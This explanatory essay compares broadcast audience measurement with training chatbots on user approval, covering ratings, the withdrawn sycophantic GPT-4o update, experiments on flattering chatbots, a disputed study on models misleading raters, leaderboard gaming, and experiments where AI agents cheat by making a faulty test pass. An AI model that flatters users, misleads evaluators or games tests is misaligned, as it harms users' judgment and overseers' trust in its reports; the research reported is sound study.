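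Broadcasting was more uniform than chatbots in that everyone who watched the same Taiwanese drama at eight o'clock saw the same scenes, whereas a chatbot responds to what each person asks. But viewers knew they were watching the same programme, and the networks didn't write viewers' letters, school essays and advertisements. A model's habits can spread through all of these under different names, and readers can't easily tell that the texts have a common source. Switching to a competitor's model helps less than changing the channel did if the two models give nearly the same answers.

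Because the models are similar, the small number of developers is a more serious concern than their market shares alone would suggest, especially for brainstorming and advice, where people want ideas or judgments that differ from their own. Still, no study has compared chatbots' effect on the variety of a society's writing with the effect of radio or television. The remedy may be cheaper than it was in broadcasting. A network can show only one programme at nine o'clock, so viewers in Steiner's model had to wait for more channels to get more variety. A chatbot can give a thousand people different answers at almost no extra cost, provided its developer finds a way to reward it for doing so.

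## The gap between viewing, liking and benefit

A developer who wants to reward variety, or anything else that approval leaves out, first has to measure it. Broadcasters have long had a similar problem, because audience measurements can capture at least four things. Attention is whether people watch or use something. Stated liking is the rating they give it when asked. Considered judgment is what they think of it later, after they have had time to compare it with the alternatives or find out whether it was right. Benefit is whether it left them better off, which they may never learn.

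Suppose a man watches a late film to the end and gives it 7 out of 10. The next day he tells a friend that he should have gone to bed, and he does badly in a job interview because he is tired. The evening would still count as a success by measures of both attention and liking.

### What people watch and what they say they want

Audience ratings measure only attention. Webster and colleagues define ratings as data on people's exposure to electronic media, and explain that modern ratings exist because advertisers wanted to buy audiences. The older figures did not reliably measure even attention. By 1961, 47 million of America's 53 million homes had television, and the average set was in use for about five hours a day. But the psychologist Gary Steiner (1963) notes in *The People Look at Television* that "use" meant only that the set was switched on.

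Steiner (not the Peter Steiner of the 1952 radio model) studied what viewers thought of the programmes they watched. Frank Stanton, who had built the program analyzer and was by then president of CBS, proposed the study in 1955. CBS paid for it, and a research bureau at Columbia University ran it with what the bureau's former director called full freedom. Besides a national survey, Steiner questioned a separate group whose viewing he knew from independent records, so he could compare what they said with what they watched. Later writers usually summarise the result by saying that viewers who asked for more informative programmes still spent most of their viewing time on entertainment.

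The comparison between what people said they wanted and what they watched can't show why the two differed, so a broadcaster couldn't take it as proof that people already got what they really wanted. Some may have told an interviewer that they wanted documentaries because it sounded respectable, and then their viewing is the better guide. Others may sincerely want one good documentary a week and, without contradiction, watch comedies on the other evenings. Still others may want to watch less television and fail to, and then what they say is closer to their considered judgment than what they do.

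In 2007, the economists Bruno Frey, Christine Benesch and Alois Stutzer looked for signs of the last group. They argued that television is tempting because its pleasures are immediate while most of its harms, such as lost sleep or neglected friends, come later. In European survey data, heavy viewers reported lower satisfaction with their lives than others, especially if their time was particularly valuable. This may be because some people watch more than is good for them, or because people who are lonely, ill or unhappy watch more as a result. Researchers can adjust for income, health and other things that a survey records, but only an experiment that changed how much people watched could settle whether heavy viewing lowers satisfaction.

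### Appreciation scores

British broadcasters have asked viewers directly how much they like programmes. Landy and Scholes, in *Getting the Most Out of Audience Appreciation Data*, trace this research to the 1950s, when each broadcaster ran its own studies. The BBC's main measure is the Appreciation Index, an average of the marks out of ten that panel members give programmes.

Even popular television series tend to get middling marks from viewers. *The Liking and Viewing of Regular TV Series* (Barwise and Ehrenberg, 1987) explains that most viewers of a series watch it irregularly, and that people who watch a series less often say they like it less. If a quarter of the audience never misses an episode and gives the series 9, while the rest watch occasionally and give it 6, the average is only 6.75, which doesn't show how much the regular viewers like it.

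Barwise and Ehrenberg found that a less popular series has fewer viewers and that those viewers also like it somewhat less, a pattern called double jeopardy. A network that cancels its least-watched series is therefore not usually cancelling its best-liked ones. This weakens the complaint that ratings leave out intense enthusiasm, although the more demanding programmes, which critics of ratings most want to protect, did get slightly higher marks. A mark out of ten also can't show that the documentary fans in the earlier example would pay ten times as much for their programme as a comedy viewer would for a third comedy.

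Whether broadcasters used these scores depended largely on who paid for them. Several European countries once collected them through the same meters that recorded viewing. According to the web page *TV Appreciation Sendungsbeurteilung*, almost all of these countries lost the service when their contracts came up for renewal, because media companies and advertising agencies, which were important customers, said they weren't interested. Public broadcasters wanted the scores because they have to show that their programmes have public value, and some countries later set up separate panels to collect them.

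The BBC consults appreciation scores when it commissions programmes. Its head of audiences for news told the trade publication Research Live that trust and appreciation are major considerations and that a public broadcaster can't base decisions on audience size alone. This is good evidence that managers see the scores, but not that a high score has ever saved a programme with few viewers from cancellation.

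### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Chatbot makers can also record attention, by counting conversations, and liking, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when liking has too much influence on training. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, when around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

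The updated GPT‑4o was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In it, the company explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update had added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This and other changes had each looked helpful separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither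 account reports retraining the model without the new signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery that signal caused.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results. It released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

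The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI says that such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. If training has made a model better at winning approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers help people more.

OpenAI said that in future it would hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but people give it later, when they may have tired of flattery as listeners tire of an overplayed song.

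### Experiments on flattery and judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

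They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

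In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes from the forum and read a single reply. An approving reply made them feel more in the right by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. Whether people were told the reply came from a human or an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgment.

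In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, without a neutral one, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves than they otherwise would. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was in the right, so feeling more justified was not necessarily a mistake. However, the approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so its approval was not exaggerated.

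Political opinions moved in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, who consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts changed people's views, while being validated made the conversations enjoyable. People also considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, which suggests that user reports would not reveal this kind of bias.

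Two further studies give a less alarming picture of ordinary chatbots. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions, to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth version without any. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for another one:

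| Version | Correct after pressure (%) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9 |
| Ordinary | 59.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 |

Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on satisfaction, trust or respect. People changed their opinions at about the same rate whichever version they talked to.

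Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good, so the less popular version brought no measurable benefit on this easy task. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a less accurate answer.

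In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others decided without help. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of its arguments supporting the user's first inclination. If people had followed it, those leaning in opposite directions would have ended up further apart.

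Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. It also made people's answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow. It probably shrank because even a flattering chatbot mentions considerations that people have overlooked, and these influence them more than further reasons for what they already think.

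A version told to be more sycophantic lost this advantage. It gave supporting arguments 77 percent of the time and left the gap between the groups about as wide as it would have been without a chatbot. It tended to reduce errors less than the ordinary version, but it made people more certain of their answers. On five-point scales, participants rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment.

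The studies conflict less than they first appear to. People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that contradicts them, but they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary models already give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make their models more sycophantic, but making them much less sycophantic would lower their user ratings.

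The effect on judgment seems to depend on what the chatbot adds. It can give someone considering an investment facts that change their first impression, but if it is told only one side of a quarrel, it has only that side to work with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in personal and political matters than in the decisions they studied, but note that in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, unlike some of the versions made to agree or disagree.

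### The claim that training teaches models to mislead raters

A model trained on raters may learn to make wrong answers look right, which is more troubling than sycophancy, where it tells people what they want to hear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reported this at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Afterwards the models were better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The paper presented this as an unintended result of standard training, and other researchers often cited it as a naturally occurring example of the problem.

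Three researchers who wanted to build on the study then examined its code. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. But the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), so for most questions the model never received the passage it needed. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding convincing, whether or not the answer was correct. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same answer letter for about 98 percent of questions.

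They then trained again, giving both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50 percent, the level of guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower than with full stories but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the poor accuracy, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original pattern.

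The new experiment covers only one of the study's three settings. The researchers did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the models on the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

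Wen replied that several popular training programs cut off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. He wrote that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check a long source. He stood by the claim that the deception was unintended. His point about raters is fair, since many do judge answers they can't fully check. But a hurried rater can still look up a passage and catch some errors, and a model that has read the story can at least try to answer correctly, neither of which was possible in the original reading task.

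The dispute also shows why it matters who gives the feedback. A paid annotator usually judges answers to someone else's questions, follows written guidelines, and may have instructions to check facts. A user who presses a thumbs-up button is judging an answer about their own essay, quarrel or business plan. Flattery works mainly on the person it flatters, so training on users' reactions rewards it more directly. The GPT-4o episode fits this pattern, because the flattery increased after OpenAI gave users' reactions a larger role. Annotators are susceptible too, as the old reward model that favoured giving in to the user showed, and they rarely learn what happened to the person who asked.

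### Entertainment, truth and help

For a comedy, liking is close to the target. If viewers laugh and are still glad a week later that they watched, the programme has done most of what it was meant to do, and no expert can prove that they weren't amused. Viewing and liking also go together fairly well in television. The main harm that approval can hide is the one Frey and colleagues had in mind, where people enjoy each programme but regret the hours they spent watching.

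When people ask a factual question or request advice, they can fully approve of an answer that is wrong. A patient may like the explanation for a wrong dose of medicine, for example. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the answer when they receive it. Viewers know when a film bored them, but someone who gets bad advice in a confident and friendly tone may never find out that it was bad.

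Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their business plans, and 70 of the plans are bad. People press thumbs-up 90 percent of the time when the chatbot praises their plan and 50 percent when it criticises it. A chatbot that judges every plan correctly praises 30 and criticises 70, so it gets 62 thumbs-up (27 + 35). A chatbot that praises every plan gets 90, but it misleads the 70 people whose plans are bad. If they had all asked for a joke instead, the chatbot with 90 thumbs-up would very probably have been better than the one with 62.

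Television and chatbots both entertain and inform. People ask chatbots for stories and jokes, and television makes news and documentaries, which viewers can't easily check, just as users can't easily check a chatbot's answers. But questions and advice make up much more of what chatbots do than of what studios do. Developers have one advantage over a news editor because they can train on problems with known answers and reward correctness directly. They can't do this for advice about a marriage or a career, which has no known correct answer. A developer could ask people a year later whether the advice had helped, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model that gave it.

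## Manipulating the audience meter and the leaderboard

A songwriter who shortens an introduction, or a chatbot that flatters its user, is at least changing the work to raise a score. A maker can also raise the score without changing the work, by interfering with the measurement.

For many years, Nielsen measured local television audiences in most American cities with paper diaries, mainly during four months of the year known as the "sweeps". Stations used the results to set their advertising prices until the next sweeps, so networks and stations saved miniseries, big films and sensational news reports for those periods. If special programmes lift a station's rating from 10 to 13 during the sweeps, advertisers afterwards pay for a rating of 13 but get 10. The diaries counted real viewers, but in unrepresentative weeks. Measuring all year removes most of the advantage of saving programmes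 this way, and Nielsen stopped using television diaries in 2018.

Allegations about film research were more serious. In December 1993 The Wall Street Journal reported claims by former employees of Joseph Farrell's National Research Group that the company had sometimes altered its findings to suit its clients. The company denied it, and outsiders couldn't check because the scores are secret. An executive who has backed a film may want a good score to show to colleagues, even if a false one is of no use to the studio.

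### How a device raised radio ratings

Since 2007, radio ratings in the largest American cities have come from the Portable People Meter, a device that a sample of people carry. An encoder at each station hides a code in its audio, and the meter credits the station when it detects that code.

The code consists of short tones. To keep them inaudible, the encoder adds a tone only where the programme has enough sound at similar frequencies to cover it. NAB Pilot, the technology arm of the American broadcasters' association, explains that pop music provides plenty of cover, while speech provides much less. Barry Blesser, research director at the equipment maker Telos Alliance, told a conference that a typical system of this kind needs tones of about 400 milliseconds, according to Radio World. At 100 milliseconds a tone becomes hard to identify, and below 25 milliseconds no meter can read it.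 Speech comes in short bursts, which cut many tones short.

Stations first changed their sound to make the code easier for the meter to detect. Some had presenters talk only over music, and others added reverb. In June 2015, Blesser wrote in *Explaining Voltair Success with the Big Lie(s)* that programmers had also cut speech and dropped whole formats to suit the meter. He had a product to defend, but others shared the suspicion. The consultancy Jacobs Media cited a FiveThirtyEight article suggesting that faulty metering had harmed smooth jazz stations.

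The product was the Voltair, a $15,000 device made by the Telos subsidiary 25-Seven Systems. Radio World reported that stations began trying it in March 2014 and that it went on sale that September. The device recalculates how much code the programme can mask and strengthens the code accordingly, by an amount the station sets on a scale from 0 to 24.

A small improvement in detection can greatly increase a station's credited listening, because Nielsen credited a full quarter-hour once the station had five minutes within it. Suppose someone hears eight minutes of a talk show within a quarter-hour, but the meter detects the code in only four. Leaving aside Nielsen's rules for filling gaps, the station gets no credit. If a stronger code lets the meter detect two more minutes, the station gets the full quarter-hour for the same programme and the same listener.

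In spring 2015 Nielsen asked stations to hold off on the Voltair while it tested the device. That July it told clients that it did not support the Voltair, which it said could produce audible flaws and earn credit for "unintelligible listening", according to notes that Radio World obtained. In the autumn Nielsen announced a stronger code. In a side-by-side test at 19 stations in Washington and Baltimore, the new code raised the average quarter-hour audience by 15 percent over the old one, Radio World's *Radio Show* reported. The president of 25-Seven, who was in the audience, said the new code sounded rather like a Voltair. Nielsen planned to give the code to every station by the end of the year.

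The manufacturer then claimed that its device still helped. A Voltair can switch between settings every quarter-hour, so a station can compare its ratings at different strengths. Telos Alliance's *Voltair Still Gives You a Ratings Advantage* (2016) gave results for two stations. The main reported gains were:

| Reported by | What changed | Gain in audience |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, 2015 | New code at 19 stations | 15% |
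| Manufacturer, 2016 | Voltair added to the new code, FM talk and music station | 7.8% |
| Manufacturer, 2016 | Voltair added to the new code, AM news and talk station | 10.3% |

Switching back and forth is a sound method because the programmes and the audience stay much the same. But Telos picked these two examples from many tests, and neither company's figures show whether the people credited with the extra listening could hear the programme.

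### Whether the Voltair was cheating or repair

Blesser argued that the Voltair let the meter detect listeners it had missed. He wrote that the system's designers had worried so much about audible tones that a person might hear a programme 20 feet from the radio while the meter lost the code at 2 feet. The opposing explanation was that stations were gaining "phantom listeners", credited from meters whose owners couldn't follow the programme. Nielsen found that the Voltair helped only in extreme conditions, such as when background noise was at least as loud as the programme, and could not say whether anyone was listening then. According to Radio World, Nielsen also found the benefit only in single-minute counts, not in the quarter-hour figures that matter most to stations.

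That last finding is hard to reconcile with the 15 percent rise in quarter-hour audience when Nielsen strengthened the code. The two methods differ, and the new code could have created some phantom listeners too. Still, Nielsen presented its change as an improvement in accuracy, which supports Blesser's claim that the old code undercounted. Blesser suggested carrying a meter away from a radio on a beach and noting where a listener can no longer hear the programme and where the meter can no longer detect the code. A public test like that, with many kinds of programme, could have shown how much of the gain was real.

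Nielsen's other objection was that only some stations had the device. Suppose two stations each have 1,000 listeners and the meter detects 800 for both. If one buys a Voltair and rises to 900, its figure becomes more accurate, but it appears to lead an equally popular rival. But if the meter detects 900 listeners for a music station and only 600 for an equally popular talk station, a device that lifts the talk station to 800 makes the comparison fairer. A Voltair could therefore correct or distort the comparison between stations, depending on who bought it, and Nielsen had no public list of buyers.

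### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the comparisons between them. Companies can test unreleased models there under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 such models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models are also ranked there.

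A company that tests 27 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score is using best-of-27, and its gain comes partly from luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is correct, but a company can exploit such errors by testing many versions. With margins that wide, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

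Arena put the gain much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The study's text gives the simulated gain as roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. The objection is sound, but real differences can be large. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

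Arena considers helping companies find their best model part of a leaderboard's purpose. This is a good defence if "best" means what Arena's users vote for. But when a company chooses among more versions, it also selects more strongly for anything else that wins votes, such as flattery, which Arena's style control doesn't correct for.

Private tests also give companies data. When the Cohere team tested three versions instead of one, it collected 19.4 percent of Arena's prompts, up from 5.9 percent. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0 to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

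### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download reached second place on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The operator published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the public version, which came 32nd. Like a miniseries made for the sweeps, the customised model got a high score for something the audience would not get afterwards.

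When the study appeared later that month, Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Arena also denied having an unstated policy, since its rules on unreleased models dated from March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to say explicitly that companies may test several versions.

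LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so by mid-2025. In September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with anomalous voting patterns and marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in. New votes reduce the part of a model's lead that is due to luck, but not the part that comes from pleasing voters more. If a model's score starts 20 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes, and 2,000 new ones count equally, the error shrinks to about 12 points.

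Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score listed before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. It still allows several private versions, states no maximum number, and lets a company withdraw a version before its score settles. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies Arena's announcements, lists no change to these rules up to 3 December 2026.

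### Whether manipulation spreads

The number of Voltairs in use rose from about 300 in spring 2015 to about 700 in August. Good results alone could explain the increase, but at least one company acted because of its rivals. *Radio One Late To The Voltair Party* (Media Confidential, 2015) reports that Radio One's chief executive told investors that most of its competitors in the big markets had the device and that his company, which was by then adopting it too, had "missed that curve". In Canada, the ratings body asked the dozen or so stations with a Voltair to remove it during tests, before it could become common there.

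Experiments with AI agents can separate the effect of seeing a rival cheat from other causes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

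When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code, which a program had labelled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and varied the record attached to it. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

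Acceptance therefore seems to work partly as permission, though even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Timing also mattered, since 82 percent of agents cheated when an honest teammate's warning came after the record had accepted the cheat they had seen, against 20 percent when that cheat carried no label. Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because certain problems make every agent in a network more likely to cheat.

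The results come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments also concern automatic scoring, not human raters, and the agents were breaking a clear rule. Nielsen only advised radio stations against using the Voltair, and stations that abstained stood to lose money. Vaid's findings make it plausible that Nielsen's hesitation encouraged other stations to buy the device, but they can't show that it did. They also suggest a risk in Arena's open permission to test many versions, because every company can learn from it that the method exists and that the operator accepts it. Singh and colleagues counted private models only until March 2025, too early to see whether more companies adopted the method.

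### Who repaired the measure

Nielsen and Arena each fixed their own measure, mostly by giving every competitor the same advantage instead of punishing those who had already used it. Nielsen strengthened every radio station's code, and Arena let every company test several versions of its chatbot. These changes made the competition fairer, but Nielsen was still measuring only attention and Arena only approval.

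The owner of a measure can also change the scores more than any station can. In 2025 Nielsen reduced the listening needed for a quarter-hour's credit to three minutes, and the average audience rose 14 percent from the year before, according to Radio Ink's *3MQ at One*. Owners also have commercial ties to the companies they measure. Stations buy Nielsen's ratings, studios paid Farrell's company, and Arena depends on AI developers for access to their models. Rivals and advertisers can complain about a shared measure, as Cohere's researchers did, but competitors never see the scores from a developer's own reward model, so the developer has to find that model's faults itself.

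## Whether optimizing for approval lowered quality

To find out whether prediction made songs, programmes or chatbot answers worse, researchers need a measure of quality that the makers weren't trying to raise, so they can't use television ratings or Arena scores. Economists say that one product has higher quality than another if everybody would choose it at the same price. *Public service broadcasting in the digital world* (Armstrong and Weeds, 2005) applies this definition to television. Better camera angles raise the quality of a football broadcast in this sense, but the definition can't rank period dramas above soap operas, because viewers disagree about which they would rather watch. Most arguments about artistic quality involve similar differences in taste, so researchers have to use indirect measures.

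Critics who list the best albums of past decades judge the music long after its marketing has ended, but they prefer some periods to others. Rolling Stone, founded in 1967, strongly favours the 1960s. Critics also tend to undervalue recent work. Albums from the last two years of the 1990s made up 7 percent of Pitchfork's 1999 list of the decade's best albums and 10 percent of its 2003 list.

Continued use is another possible measure of quality, since a song that people still play after twenty years must have some merit, but it is still a form of approval, only later. Radio airplay isn't fully independent of prediction, because stations test songs on listeners before choosing what to play. Expert panels notice faults that casual readers miss, but experts who trained in similar places may follow the same fashions. Correctness is the least biased measure where a program can check it, but it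 doesn't apply to a song or a love story.

### Recorded music since Napster

Waldfogel (2011), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, asked whether file sharing, which took off with Napster in 1999, had reduced the supply of good new music. He measured quality by critics' lists and by continued use. His first index combines 88 critics' rankings from English-speaking countries and counts how many albums or songs from each year made the lists. For each list, he excluded the year it appeared and the year before, to limit the bias against recent work.

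His other two indices compare music from different years at the same age. One uses airplay on 2,000 radio stations from 2004 to 2008, and the other uses the gold and platinum certificates that the American record industry awards for sales. If songs from 1985 made up 1.0 percent of airplay at twenty years old, and songs from 1986 made up 1.1 percent at the same age, 1986 scores about 10 percent higher on the airplay index.

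| Index | Up to 1999 | After 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' lists | Peak in 1970, fall to about 1980, partial recovery in the mid-1990s, then decline | Stable, 23 percent below the average for 1960–1999 |
| Airplay | Peak in 1970, fall to the mid-1980s, slight recovery, then decline | Sharp rise to a level last seen in the mid-1970s |
| Sales certificates | Fairly steady fall from 1970 | Rise until about 2008 |

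None of the indices fell after 1999, although the industry's revenue dropped sharply. The evidence that quality rose is weaker because it comes only from the two measures of use. In the airplay data, songs from 2000 were at most eight years old and songs from 2008 were new, so part of the rise could be due to stations playing recent music more.

Waldfogel attributes the results to falling costs. Promoting a hit single on the radio cost about $150,000 in the mid-1980s. By 2010 a musician could buy recording software for about $100, put a song on iTunes for $9.99 and reach listeners through YouTube. Small labels could therefore release music that the large companies would have rejected. Independent labels released 50 of Pitchfork's top 100 albums in both the 1980s and the 1990s, and 60 in the 2000s.

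Audience research alone can't explain both the long decline after 1970 and the recovery of the measures of use in the 2000s, because stations were still testing songs on listeners during the recovery.

### More programmes and better hits

*The Random Long Tail and the Golden Age of Television* (Waldfogel, 2016) makes the same argument in a more general form. If producers can't tell in advance which programmes will succeed, each new programme is like a random draw, and the best programme will tend to be better when more are made. This is best-of-n sampling with the audience as the judge. If quality follows a fixed bell curve, the best of 25 new programmes will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 will be 2.75 above it.

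The number of new American television series grew from about 25 a year before 1980 to about 100 in 2000 and more than 200 a year after 2010. On the film and television site IMDb, users' ratings of each year's ten best new series rose by about 0.03 points a year on a ten-point scale, or 1.3 points over 45 years, while the average for all series fell slightly. Ratings for the top 5 percent of each year's series rose only about a fifth as fast as those for the top ten, which suggests that most of the improvement at the top came from making more programmes. IMDb users may simply prefer newer series, but critics' scores from 2000 to 2015 show a similar pattern, with the best series improving and the average unchanged.

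Neither of Waldfogel's studies measures how far producers relied on predictions, and the best evidence on that is what the gatekeepers turned down. HBO, a subscription channel, rejected both *Mad Men* and *Breaking Bad*, and we know these were mistakes only because the cable channel AMC made both shows. If a few companies use a weak predictor to decide what gets made, it can therefore lower the quality of the best work even when nobody optimizes hard against it.

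### Who pays for television

In 1961 Newton Minow, the chairman of the FCC, told broadcasters that anyone who watched their stations all day would see "a vast wasteland". Advertising may be part of the reason. Armstrong and Weeds argue that it weakens the incentive to improve programmes as well as to vary them. Suppose an improvement costs £500, is worth £1 to each of a programme's 1,000 regular viewers, and attracts 100 new ones. If advertisers pay £1 per viewer, the improvement would earn the channel only £100, so the channel doesn't make it. A subscription channel could make the improvement and charge its regular viewers £1 more each, collecting £1,000.

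In the model Armstrong and Weeds use, quality is therefore higher on subscription channels, though viewers may be worse off because they pay more. *Program Quality Competition in Broadcasting Markets* uses a model with different assumptions, in which subscription channels pass all their advertising income on to viewers as lower prices and programme quality can be lower than on free channels. Because the result depends on the assumptions, theory alone can't settle which system produces better television.

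Awards data favour subscription channels over broadcast networks. The networks received over 90 percent of nominations for the Emmys, American television's main awards, until the late 1980s. By 2015, according to Waldfogel's figures, they received about a third, while the subscription channels HBO and Showtime received about 20 percent. HBO and Showtime had launched 50 new series since 2010, compared with about 350 for the broadcasters, so they received roughly four times as many nominations per new series, although nominations also go to older series. TheWrap's *2026 Emmy Nominations by Network* (2026) lists 122 nominations for HBO Max alone, compared with 104 for ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox together.

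People who work in television choose the nominees, so nominations are a measure independent of audience size, but they reflect the industry's taste. Subscription channels also differ from broadcasters in ways unrelated to advertising, such as being exempt from broadcast decency rules. And AMC made two of the most admired dramas of the period even though it carries advertisements.

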